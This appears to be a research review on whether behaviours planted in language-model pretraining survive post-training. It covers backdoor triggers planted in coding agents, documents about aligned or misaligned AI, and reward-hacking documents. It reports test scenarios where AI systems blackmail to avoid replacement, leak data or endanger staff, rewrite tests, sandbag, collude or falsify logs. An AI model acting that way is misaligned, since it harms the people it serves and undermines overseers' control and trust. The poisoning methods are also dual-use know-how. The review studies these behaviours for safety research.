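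With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rate after all stages was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These rates followed neither the number of documents, which was the same for all three models, nor their share of the training data, which was highest for the smallest. Each figure comes from one run, and results can vary widely between seeds. At the 0.1% dose, the middle model's score for the file path ranged from 24% to 84%. The figure of 250 documents is therefore best read as a result about learning simple triggers, not as a general threshold for behaviours that last.

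### Why rare triggers may last

A common explanation for why planted behaviours persist is that post-training seldom includes their triggers. If a trigger is a string that nobody types, no fine-tuning example will pair it with a normal reply. Reinforcement learning also can't penalise a response that the model never gives during training.

In mathematical terms, let $L_p$ be the model's loss on the planted response. When the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ to improve on an ordinary example, $L_p$ changes by approximately

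$$\Delta L_p \approx -\eta\, g_p \cdot g_o,$$

where $g_p$ and $g_o$ are the gradients of the loss on the planted response and on the ordinary example. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the planted response survives. If they point in opposing directions, the loss rises and the response weakens. A rare trigger should keep the overlap small, but it can't guarantee this, because the same weights process all text.

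According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning may leave a rare trigger untouched, but it also changes the network's internal connections and could erase the trigger's effect. The idea that triggers survive because they are rare is therefore a hypothesis, and much of the evidence on it comes from triggers that researchers planted in models that were already pretrained.

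Some of that evidence supports it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) shows that an arbitrary keyword can still control a model's output after fine-tuning on a task such as judging sentiment. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), triggers survived better and more consistently the less they resembled the words in the fine-tuning data. The small effect of DPO and reinforcement learning on the agents is also consistent with it.

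A trigger can fade even when later training never includes it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a trigger in coding agents by fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then cut the rate at which the agents responded to the trigger from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. The lack of trigger examples in later training can explain why the response survived reinforcement learning, but not why it fell so much during supervised fine-tuning.

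Other clean training has removed triggers almost completely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple triggers fell to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger for harmful answers at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the response to nearly zero. DPO also deactivated a trigger from supervised fine-tuning in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), though it had hardly affected the triggers planted in the agents' pretraining.

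Common words can also survive fine-tuning as triggers. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the word "the" kept its planted effect after fine-tuning on product reviews, although it was very common in them. The words "great" and "bad" lost much of theirs, probably because judging a review depends on such words, so fine-tuning changes how the model handles them but can leave its handling of "the" unchanged. A trigger's survival may depend more on whether later training needs to change the model's use of the word than on how often the word occurs.

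It is unclear whether the agents' results also count against rarity. The natural file path did far better than the rare string, but the two tests differed in other ways. The file path came in requests to set something up, where running a command is a natural reply, while the rare string came with unrelated tasks. The gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so it may reflect how well the models learned each trigger rather than how well each one lasted. The file path might also have been as absent from the post-training data as the rare string.

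To test whether triggers survive because post-training never corrects them, researchers could plant several equally rare triggers in one pretraining run, with the same number of examples of each, and check that the model had learned them equally well. They would then pair some of the triggers with normal replies in post-training, varying the number of examples per trigger, and leave the others out. If the explanation is right, the omitted triggers should last much longer. If all the triggers faded at the same rate, the general change in the weights would matter more than the missing corrections.

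## Documents about how an AI behaves and the dispositions they leave

Some researchers try to give a model a general disposition, such as honesty or compassion, that should show in any conversation rather than only when a planted trigger appears. They train the model on documents about how AI systems behave, then check whether it behaves that way itself. The idea is that writing about AI shapes the models trained on it, and that the effect lasts through post-training. If so, stories and research papers about dangerous AI could make models behave worse, while documents about well-behaved AI could improve them.

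### How a description could become a disposition

A base model can continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a pirate because it has learned from its training data how such people talk and act. "AI assistant" is another such role, so when a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what an assistant would do next and can draw on the news reports, film plots and research papers about AI in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses statements from training that don't appear in the prompt.

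The idea can be written as a sum over the kinds of character $c$ that a model associates with AI:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{AI}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{AI})\, P(\text{action} \mid c).$$

Suppose a model can simulate two such characters, a loyal one that takes a harmful action 5% of the time and a scheming one that takes it 95% of the time. If the model gives the scheming character a weight of 45%, it will take the harmful action 45.5% of the time. If documents about loyal AI reduce that weight to 5%, the figure falls to 9.5%, even though the model can still predict how a schemer would behave.

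These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such weights directly. But the picture explains why a description of the assistant might be enough without any examples of its replies, and it suggests why the effect might last. According to the persona selection model, an account that several of these researchers use, post-training picks out and refines a character that the model already learned in pretraining. This is the earlier claim that post-training can only draw on what pretraining supplied, applied to character.

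### Fifteen million documents about AI

The largest direct test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It measures how a base model behaves in the role of an AI, using 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. The misaligned action always offers the AI something useful, such as resources or protection from being shut down. In one question, an AI has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals while hiding this from the people who check it.

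For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, Tice and colleagues then used other language models to write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. They number almost 15 million and total about 11 billion tokens. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

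Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format. The first model had the ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other web text. The third had negative documents added to the ordinary data, and the fourth had positive ones. In each case, the added documents made up about 1% of the data in both stages.

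All four models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training were measured with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
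|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, much larger than removing text about AI. They worked as well on the textbook questions as on those that had matching documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without text about AI has no examples of an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so it has little basis for doing the same.

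The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. On the article questions, the model with ordinary data and the model with negative documents both scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On the textbook questions, the negative documents made no difference. Removing text about AI had a clearer effect, but part of this could come from how the models handled the format. The model with ordinary data was the most inclined to choose an answer by its position, which pulls the score towards 50% because every question appeared with the options in both orders.

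### What post-training left in place

The fairest way to measure persistence is to use a similar prompt before and after post-training. After post-training, with "You are an AI assistant" as the system prompt, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 41% of the time, and the model trained with positive documents chose it 12%. The gap between the two models was 36 points before post-training and 29 points afterwards, so about four fifths of it remained.

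But the post-training hardly addressed these behaviours, and lowered the rate for ordinary data only from 45% to 41% under that prompt. Tice and colleagues point out that their safety examples mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test questions are about an AI that deceives people or seeks power. The positive disposition therefore survived training that did little to target it, as rare triggers often do. It might not survive training that encouraged the opposite disposition, and Tice and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning.

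Ordinary training can reach similar scores without these documents. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose post-training recipe they had followed except for the reinforcement learning. When told it was an AI assistant, it chose the misaligned action 14% of the time, compared with 12% for their model trained with positive documents. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose it 8% of the time, slightly less than their model's 9%. These models differ from theirs in many ways, but the comparison suggests that positive documents may partly make up for weaknesses in the baseline model, which other training can also correct.

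After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data, under every system prompt. This is hard to explain if descriptions of bad behaviour simply teach a model to predict bad behaviour from itself, because the first model should then have stayed worse than the second, or at best matched it.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI systems deceiving their developers may recognise deception more reliably, and so avoid it once post-training favours harmless behaviour. That would also explain why post-training did so little for the model trained without text about AI. But adding negative documents only late in base training left the model worse than the baseline even after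 post-training, which this explanation doesn't account for.

In another odd result, the rate of misaligned choices in the run with negative documents dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no explanation. Each model cost about $35,000, so they could not afford to repeat runs with different seeds. Their error margins cover only differences between prompts, so it's unclear how much of the result would recur in a repeat run. A useful control would use documents that discuss the same situations and both options without revealing what the AI chose. If these lowered the rate after post-training as much as the negative documents did, familiarity with the subject would be the likely cause.

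### How close the tests are to the documents

The positive documents were written around the article questions, with thousands of documents for each one. A model trained on them could do well on those questions by remembering that the AI in such a situation makes the aligned choice. No documents covered the textbook questions, so a model couldn't answer those by remembering particular situations. But both sets of questions were written by the same model, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. The trained model could have learned that an AI in a story about deception or shutdown picks the responsible option, without becoming more trustworthy in other ways.

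Other results in the study support this. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining. One rewrote out-of-copyright novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other told stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both had much less effect than the targeted documents. The second did help somewhat when the prompt cast the model as that character, which supports the idea that a model learns what a named role does. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the tests. The fiction may also have had less effect because long stories are mostly plot and scenery.

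Results on a personality test were similar. The positive documents lowered base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broad traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the differences. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Training on the positive documents modestly lowered the average score on seven benchmarks, from 49% to 45%, but common-sense reasoning about physical objects fell from 66% to 55%.

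All of these tests measure what a model would choose, not what it does when it has tools and a long task. Models of this size can't do such tasks well enough for a fair test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the same hypothesis for AI agents.

### Reward hacking described but never shown

An earlier experiment at Anthropic measured behaviour more directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (a different group from those who studied brackets and planted commands in agents) tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking could make it more likely to do it. Reward hacking means chasing a reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes.

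Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as often reward hacking and the other as never doing so. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length in similar vocabulary, but neither contains an example of it. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. To measure reward hacking, they gave the models file-processing tasks with an incentive to cut corners, for example by writing a review that ignores a product's faults.

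| Model | No documents | Claude hacks rewards | Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in a series of test models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A version of Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Statements about Claude therefore changed the models' behaviour in both directions, though less consistently in smaller models. In one smaller model, the first set of documents did not increase reward hacking, and in another, the second set did not reduce it. The pattern was clearer in the models' written reasoning, where the first set increased mentions of maximising reward more in larger models. In the largest model, these mentions rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of answers. This fits the proposed mechanism, since larger models should be better at applying a fact about Claude to their own situation.

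The effects mostly faded with realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues applied either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Both removed the increase in attempts to overwrite coding tests, which had been very rare even with the documents (0.09% of answers, against 0.02% without them). Both also removed the increase in deception, except for a small rise in one version of reinforcement learning. A slight increase in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable. The effects persisted more through reinforcement learning than through fine-tuning, probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers rather than answers from elsewhere. Developers normally use both, which would presumably remove more of the effects.

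A further experiment suggests that a disposition can persist without showing. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which the models rarely talked about seeking reward. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a simple setting that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack, but those that had first been trained on documents saying that Claude hacks rewards reasoned about reward much more often. This difference would not have shown up in a test straight after fine-tuning. The group calls all of this work preliminary, and it used far more text about a single behaviour than a model would normally be trained on.

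### Compassion for animals from about 2,700 documents

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment on concern for animals, a value that developers seldom train for. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 model-written documents linking this concern with good results in fields such as farming and planning. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then judged replies to 26 questions about the treatment of animals.

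The model became noticeably more compassionate when the documents claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals than when they praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. One would expect this if the model applies what it has read about AI to itself.

The main comparison started with two copies of a version of Llama that could already follow instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

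| Unrelated fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The 36-point advantage was gone after 5,000 examples, which counts against the paper's claim that the documents produce increases that survive later fine-tuning. A separate test gives the claim some support, because training on the animal documents also raised compassion towards people, and that increase was still significant after fine-tuning. The comparison in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the documents supplied 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million. Part of the change in scores may also reflect how well the models answered questions in general, since the second model's score rose by 11 points during training unrelated to animals.

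Tice and colleagues found that most of their effect remained after training on more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. But in their experiment on AI identity, they started from a base model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion. Another possible reason is that Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens and changed all the weights, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only a small set of added weights.

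### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

The documents in these studies describe an AI from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added text written in the future assistant's voice to the pretraining data. They wrote a constitution, a list of numbered articles on values such as honesty, privacy and human dignity. A language model then read part of a web page and wrote a short first-person comment on it, citing any relevant articles. A comment on a page that mocked disabled people, for example, might explain what is wrong with the page and cite the article on dignity.

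They inserted these reflections at random points in about 10% of the documents, split evenly between harmful and harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added only 0.55% to the training data. A special marker came before each one, and the same marker later opened the assistant's replies in post-training. The method is therefore closer to training the model in the assistant's role early than to training it on descriptions of that role.

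The largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some saw reflections from the start, some only in midtraining, and some not at all, but all had the same fine-tuning. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with early reflections chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model with none. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the model with none favoured learning and creativity. Adding reflections only in midtraining brought no such improvement, though it was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals.

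The model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had beaten the baseline on the dilemmas by only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes with one run each can't establish a trend. They also measured which option the model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often don't pick one in free-form answers.

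In tests on smaller models, when the reflections were in the third person or merely summarised the page, the model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without reflections. The speaker in the reflections therefore has to be the character that will become the assistant, and adding more thoughtful text to the training data is not enough.

Post-training also has to draw on that character, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In their standard setup, the fine-tuning answers were written with the same constitution and in the same style as the reflections. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. So the disposition survived post-training that resembled the reflections, which is an easier test than the one Tice and colleagues used. In an earlier report on the smaller models, Minder, Jiao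 and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks depended on reusing the marker. In the larger study, the marker made little difference and the content of the answers mattered more.

To test whether the values came from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average across five such articles. The baseline never did, but nothing in its training indicated that the article existed. The result shows that something from pretraining reached the assistant's replies, though citing an article is a much weaker sign of a value than acting on that value.

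Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values in all the models, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. The early reflections did not protect refusals. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented the increase. Evidently, a model's preferences in dilemmas and its refusals can change separately, so one may last when the other doesn't.

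### The objection that planting could backfire

An essay called *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that positive documents might work in today's models and do harm in more capable ones. Its author calls the argument speculative. It runs as follows:

1. The documents are invented, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in them.
2. Language models are good at inferring where a text comes from, so a capable model could recognise them as fabricated.
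3. Once the model understands that it is an AI in training, it may conclude that its developers tried to mislead it about the world because they did not trust it.
4. Its character has to fit that conclusion, and fiction offers a ready-made one: the child who discovers that his parents lied to him, and rebels.

Such a model would be inclined to deceive its developers, and its deceptive character might be as hard to remove as the good character was meant to be. The author would rather train on honest material, such as a constitution that states principles without making false claims about the world.

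One reply to the essay is that there is no evidence for any of this, and that a model with good dispositions from the start is less likely to resent its training than one that acquires them later. Developers could also avoid deceiving the model by labelling the documents as synthetic stories and explaining their purpose, which the essay's author supports. The commenter who proposed this expects labels to barely change the effect, because Slocum and colleagues found that the stated reliability of a source hardly changed how well a model absorbed planted beliefs. The essay's author answers that the same work found planted beliefs to be brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that it used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the collection by Tice and colleagues.

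Another reply is an objection to the third step. A model is unlikely to understand its situation during pretraining, so it would have to recall the documents in detail later and hold them against its developers. By then it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The author thinks it would have a reason, because a false news report about AI makes a claim about the world, unlike a generated mathematics problem.

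That distinction makes the compassion documents the most exposed to the objection, since their template credits findings about AI to randomly chosen institutions. The reflections are the least exposed, because they give opinions about real web pages. None of the experiments tests the objection. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal distrust in a model that knew which answer its developers wanted, and models with a few billion parameters may not be capable of the reasoning involved. Researchers could test the objection directly by training two much larger models on the same documents, labelled as invented for one and presented as fact for the other. They could then tell both models how the documents were made and compare how honest the models remained when they believed nobody was checking.

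## The view that later training overrides planted behaviours

Tice and colleagues' positive documents kept most of their effect through post-training, but that post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that frontier laboratories now commonly use. Sceptics say this made the test too easy. They think an assistant's behaviour in realistic work depends mostly on the training that taught it to do that work, and that earlier documents matter only in situations that closely resemble them.

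### OpenAI's repetition with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents in a close imitation of its production training. It made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI makes the aligned choice. The second trained on the same number of documents in which an AI makes the misaligned choice, such as a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. The third trained on neither set.

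All three versions then had the same reasoning post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the versions were about equally good at science questions and competitive programming.

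| Tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' two-option questions | Positive documents best, no documents next, negative documents worst |
| Seven chat tests | Both sets of documents mostly alike, and at or above no documents |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average |

On the two-option questions, the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

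The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two document sets gave similar scores on five of the seven tests. The positive set gave better scores on the blackmail test, and the negative set gave better scores on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting people's well-being.

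In the agentic tests, a model could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. The version with positive documents did best on tests of collusion between agents and falsifying logs, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

The documents therefore had less effect on tests that resembled them less. This suggests that the models had learned how an AI in this kind of story behaves rather than a general disposition. But the agentic tests also differed from the others in measuring what a model does over a whole task rather than which prepared answer it picks. Each version also had only one training run, so a small effect on agents could have gone unnoticed.

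### How scores moved during reinforcement learning

On every chat test except blackmail, the models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI reports that the amount of reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents on both the chat and the agentic tests. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, because the reinforcement learning contained no safety training and still had more effect than 340 million tokens about how AI systems behave.

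The pattern was different on the two-option questions, where scores stayed level or fell slightly during reinforcement learning with positive documents or none. With negative documents, they rose and then fell. OpenAI writes in its summary that the harm from negative documents tends to disappear during reasoning training, even on tests close to the documents. The rise fits that description, but the later fall doesn't, and OpenAI still reports a clear difference between the three versions on these questions.

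It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning overrode anything on the agentic tests. Showing that it did would require finding a difference between the versions before reinforcement learning and none afterwards. The three versions might have ended up alike because the documents had never affected how they behave as agents. OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence that such documents generalise poorly than that later training erases their effects.

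### What the differences from the earlier study can explain

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per model | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, or only late | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
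| Post-training | Fine-tuning and DPO, with some safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training |
| Tests | Two-option questions and a personality test | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

The smaller amount of text and its late placement probably don't explain much. In one of their late versions, Tice and colleagues used 500 million tokens of positive documents in a short final stage before post-training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had documents throughout. That difference is small, though Brazilek and Tidmarsh consider late placement somewhat less effective and suggest that their results on animals may understate what earlier insertion could do. However, OpenAI raises the possibility that 340 million tokens was too few, and a larger model that has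 already been trained on far more text might need more.

The stronger baseline could explain the smaller gaps on the two-option questions. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training, so it had plenty of room to improve. If a model already makes the aligned choice 95% of the time, the documents can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. This explanation fits the chat tests less well, because their scores could still rise during reinforcement learning.

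The change in post-training might matter a great deal, but the model changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. The two studies' results broadly agree on the questions they share, even on the harm from negative documents added late. They differ mainly on how much a model's answers to such questions reveal about its behaviour elsewhere, and Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests.

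A defender of the earlier study could reply that the documents still had an effect after heavy reinforcement learning, and that the positive ones helped on the scheming tests most like their scenarios. That is encouraging for developers who know which situations they want to cover. But this defence relies on picking out the favourable tests after seeing the results, and the effect on checking long documents was in the opposite direction.

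### Why documents about misaligned AI can improve behaviour

On the chat tests, the model never behaved worse with negative documents than with no documents, and on some tests it behaved substantially better. OpenAI says it has no good explanation, but it offers a suggestion similar to the one Tice and colleagues gave for a similar result. Documents of both kinds may make the subject more salient, meaning that the model more readily recognises when an AI could misbehave. Reinforcement learning might then teach it good behaviour from fewer examples.

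A simple model shows how salience could outweigh a bad example. Let $s$ be the probability that a model recognises such a situation, $g$ the probability that it behaves well if it does, and $b$ the probability that it behaves well if it doesn't:

$$P(\text{good behaviour}) = s\,g + (1-s)\,b .$$

Suppose that $s = 0.5$, $g = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, which gives 75%. If negative documents raise $s$ to 0.8 but lower $g$ to 0.85, the result is 80%. The model has learned something bad from the documents and still behaves better overall. (These numbers are invented.)

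On this view, the benefit should appear before reinforcement learning starts. If salience instead makes learning faster, as OpenAI suggests, the advantage over the model trained without the documents should grow during reinforcement learning. This second explanation also requires a source of good behaviour for the model to learn from, and it isn't obvious what that source was when training rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems.

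The higher scores may have other explanations. OpenAI notes that the documents might make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, which would raise its score without making it more trustworthy. Extra training on any text might also have helped, since the baseline skipped that stage.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

OpenAI compares its puzzle to a result about toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text the models wrote in response to prompts about demographic groups.

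| Method applied after pretraining | No forum text | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering pushes a model's internal vectors away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The forum text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method then worked better on it. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 22 points with forum text and by less than 3 without it. After supervised fine-tuning, though, the two models' scores differed by less than two points.

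Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts, so the directions that represent different concepts have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$, they measure its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j| .$$

When toxicity overlaps strongly with a harmless concept, suppressing one disturbs the other. In a tiny network, giving a rare pattern more training data reduced its overlap with other patterns. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers also detected toxic text slightly better from the internal vectors of a model trained on forum text. With DPO, however, toxicity was lowest at 15% forum text and rose again at 20%.

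This makes the salience explanation more plausible, but the analogy is loose. The forum text was present from the start of pretraining and made up a large share of the data, while OpenAI's documents came in a short stage at the end. DPO also trained the models towards preferred answers, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning had no comparable signal about good conduct.

A later study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether the content of the documents matters. Its co-authors include Tice and Tomek Korbak, who led the OpenAI study. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice while telling it that it was in quarantine, and tested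 it without the invented word.

On tests unrelated to the advice, documents about unsafe behaviour in quarantine lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points on average. Documents about harmless behaviour, such as an AI that turns every conversation to baking while in quarantine, lowered it by about 13 points. O'Brien and colleagues mention salience as one possible reason, though here the salient idea would be that behaviour can differ between contexts, not AI safety itself. When they used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice, the harmless documents no longer worked, so what the documents said mattered more in that setting.

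This experiment also partly supports the sceptics. A sentence or two in the fine-tuning prompt telling the model that it was a harmful assistant worked about as well as 300 million tokens of documents on the unrelated tests, and better on the advice itself.

### A few contrary examples against 190 million tokens

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave their models later training that directly contradicted the documents, which neither OpenAI nor Tice and colleagues did. The experiment is set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. In most of the later fine-tuning examples, the crew the charter favours is also the cheapest, so the examples don't show which motive is correct.

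A 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, followed it in 90% of test cases where the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

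The figure of 2% makes the result look more surprising than it is, because the other 98% of examples say nothing about which motive is right. If the model treated the examples as evidence, its odds of following the charter would change as

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \prod_{k=1}^{164} r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th contrary example if the charter is the right motive, divided by its probability if price is. Going from 90% to 13% means dividing the odds by about 60. Spread over 164 examples, each needs to favour price by only about 2.5%. Training doesn't literally work like this, but the calculation shows why documents that suggest a motive may carry little weight against examples that demonstrate the opposite.

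In conversation, the model still recited the charter's rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The reinforcement learning experiment is closer to OpenAI's, since it included no contrary examples. Baines and colleagues used another model, with 26 billion parameters, and rewarded it for correct choices in ambiguous cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents had raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points over a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models tended to choose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the charter documents had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and it shrank slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning but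 still picked the cheapest crew.

A likely reason is that finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying the charter, which ranks crews through a series of tie-breaks. A model that tries to follow the charter will make more mistakes and receive less reward, even in cases where both motives lead to the same correct answer. Reinforcement learning would then favour the easier method, much as it favoured the more accurate answer format in most of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

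In a separate test, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuned them on code that used only four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models applied the other four rules less often, although the code did not contradict them. Most of the results in both settings come from single runs, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers may have better methods.

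### When later training agrees with the documents

Documents can affect how agents behave if later training reinforces the same principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the specification. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

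| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The figures are the rates at which the models took the harmful action. Neither documents nor fine-tuning alone had nearly as much effect as the combination. The documents had only about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI's, so OpenAI's finding of no effect on agents doesn't mean that documents can't influence agentic behaviour. A plausible explanation for the different results is that nothing in OpenAI's post-training connected the documents to the model's own conduct.

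Even this result partly supports the sceptics. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on as many as 80,000 examples with written reasoning, it took almost no harmful actions, even without any documents. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of 10 to 60 depending on the model and the type of example. They warn that this advantage may not last through large amounts of reasoning training, though a harder test might still reveal a difference.

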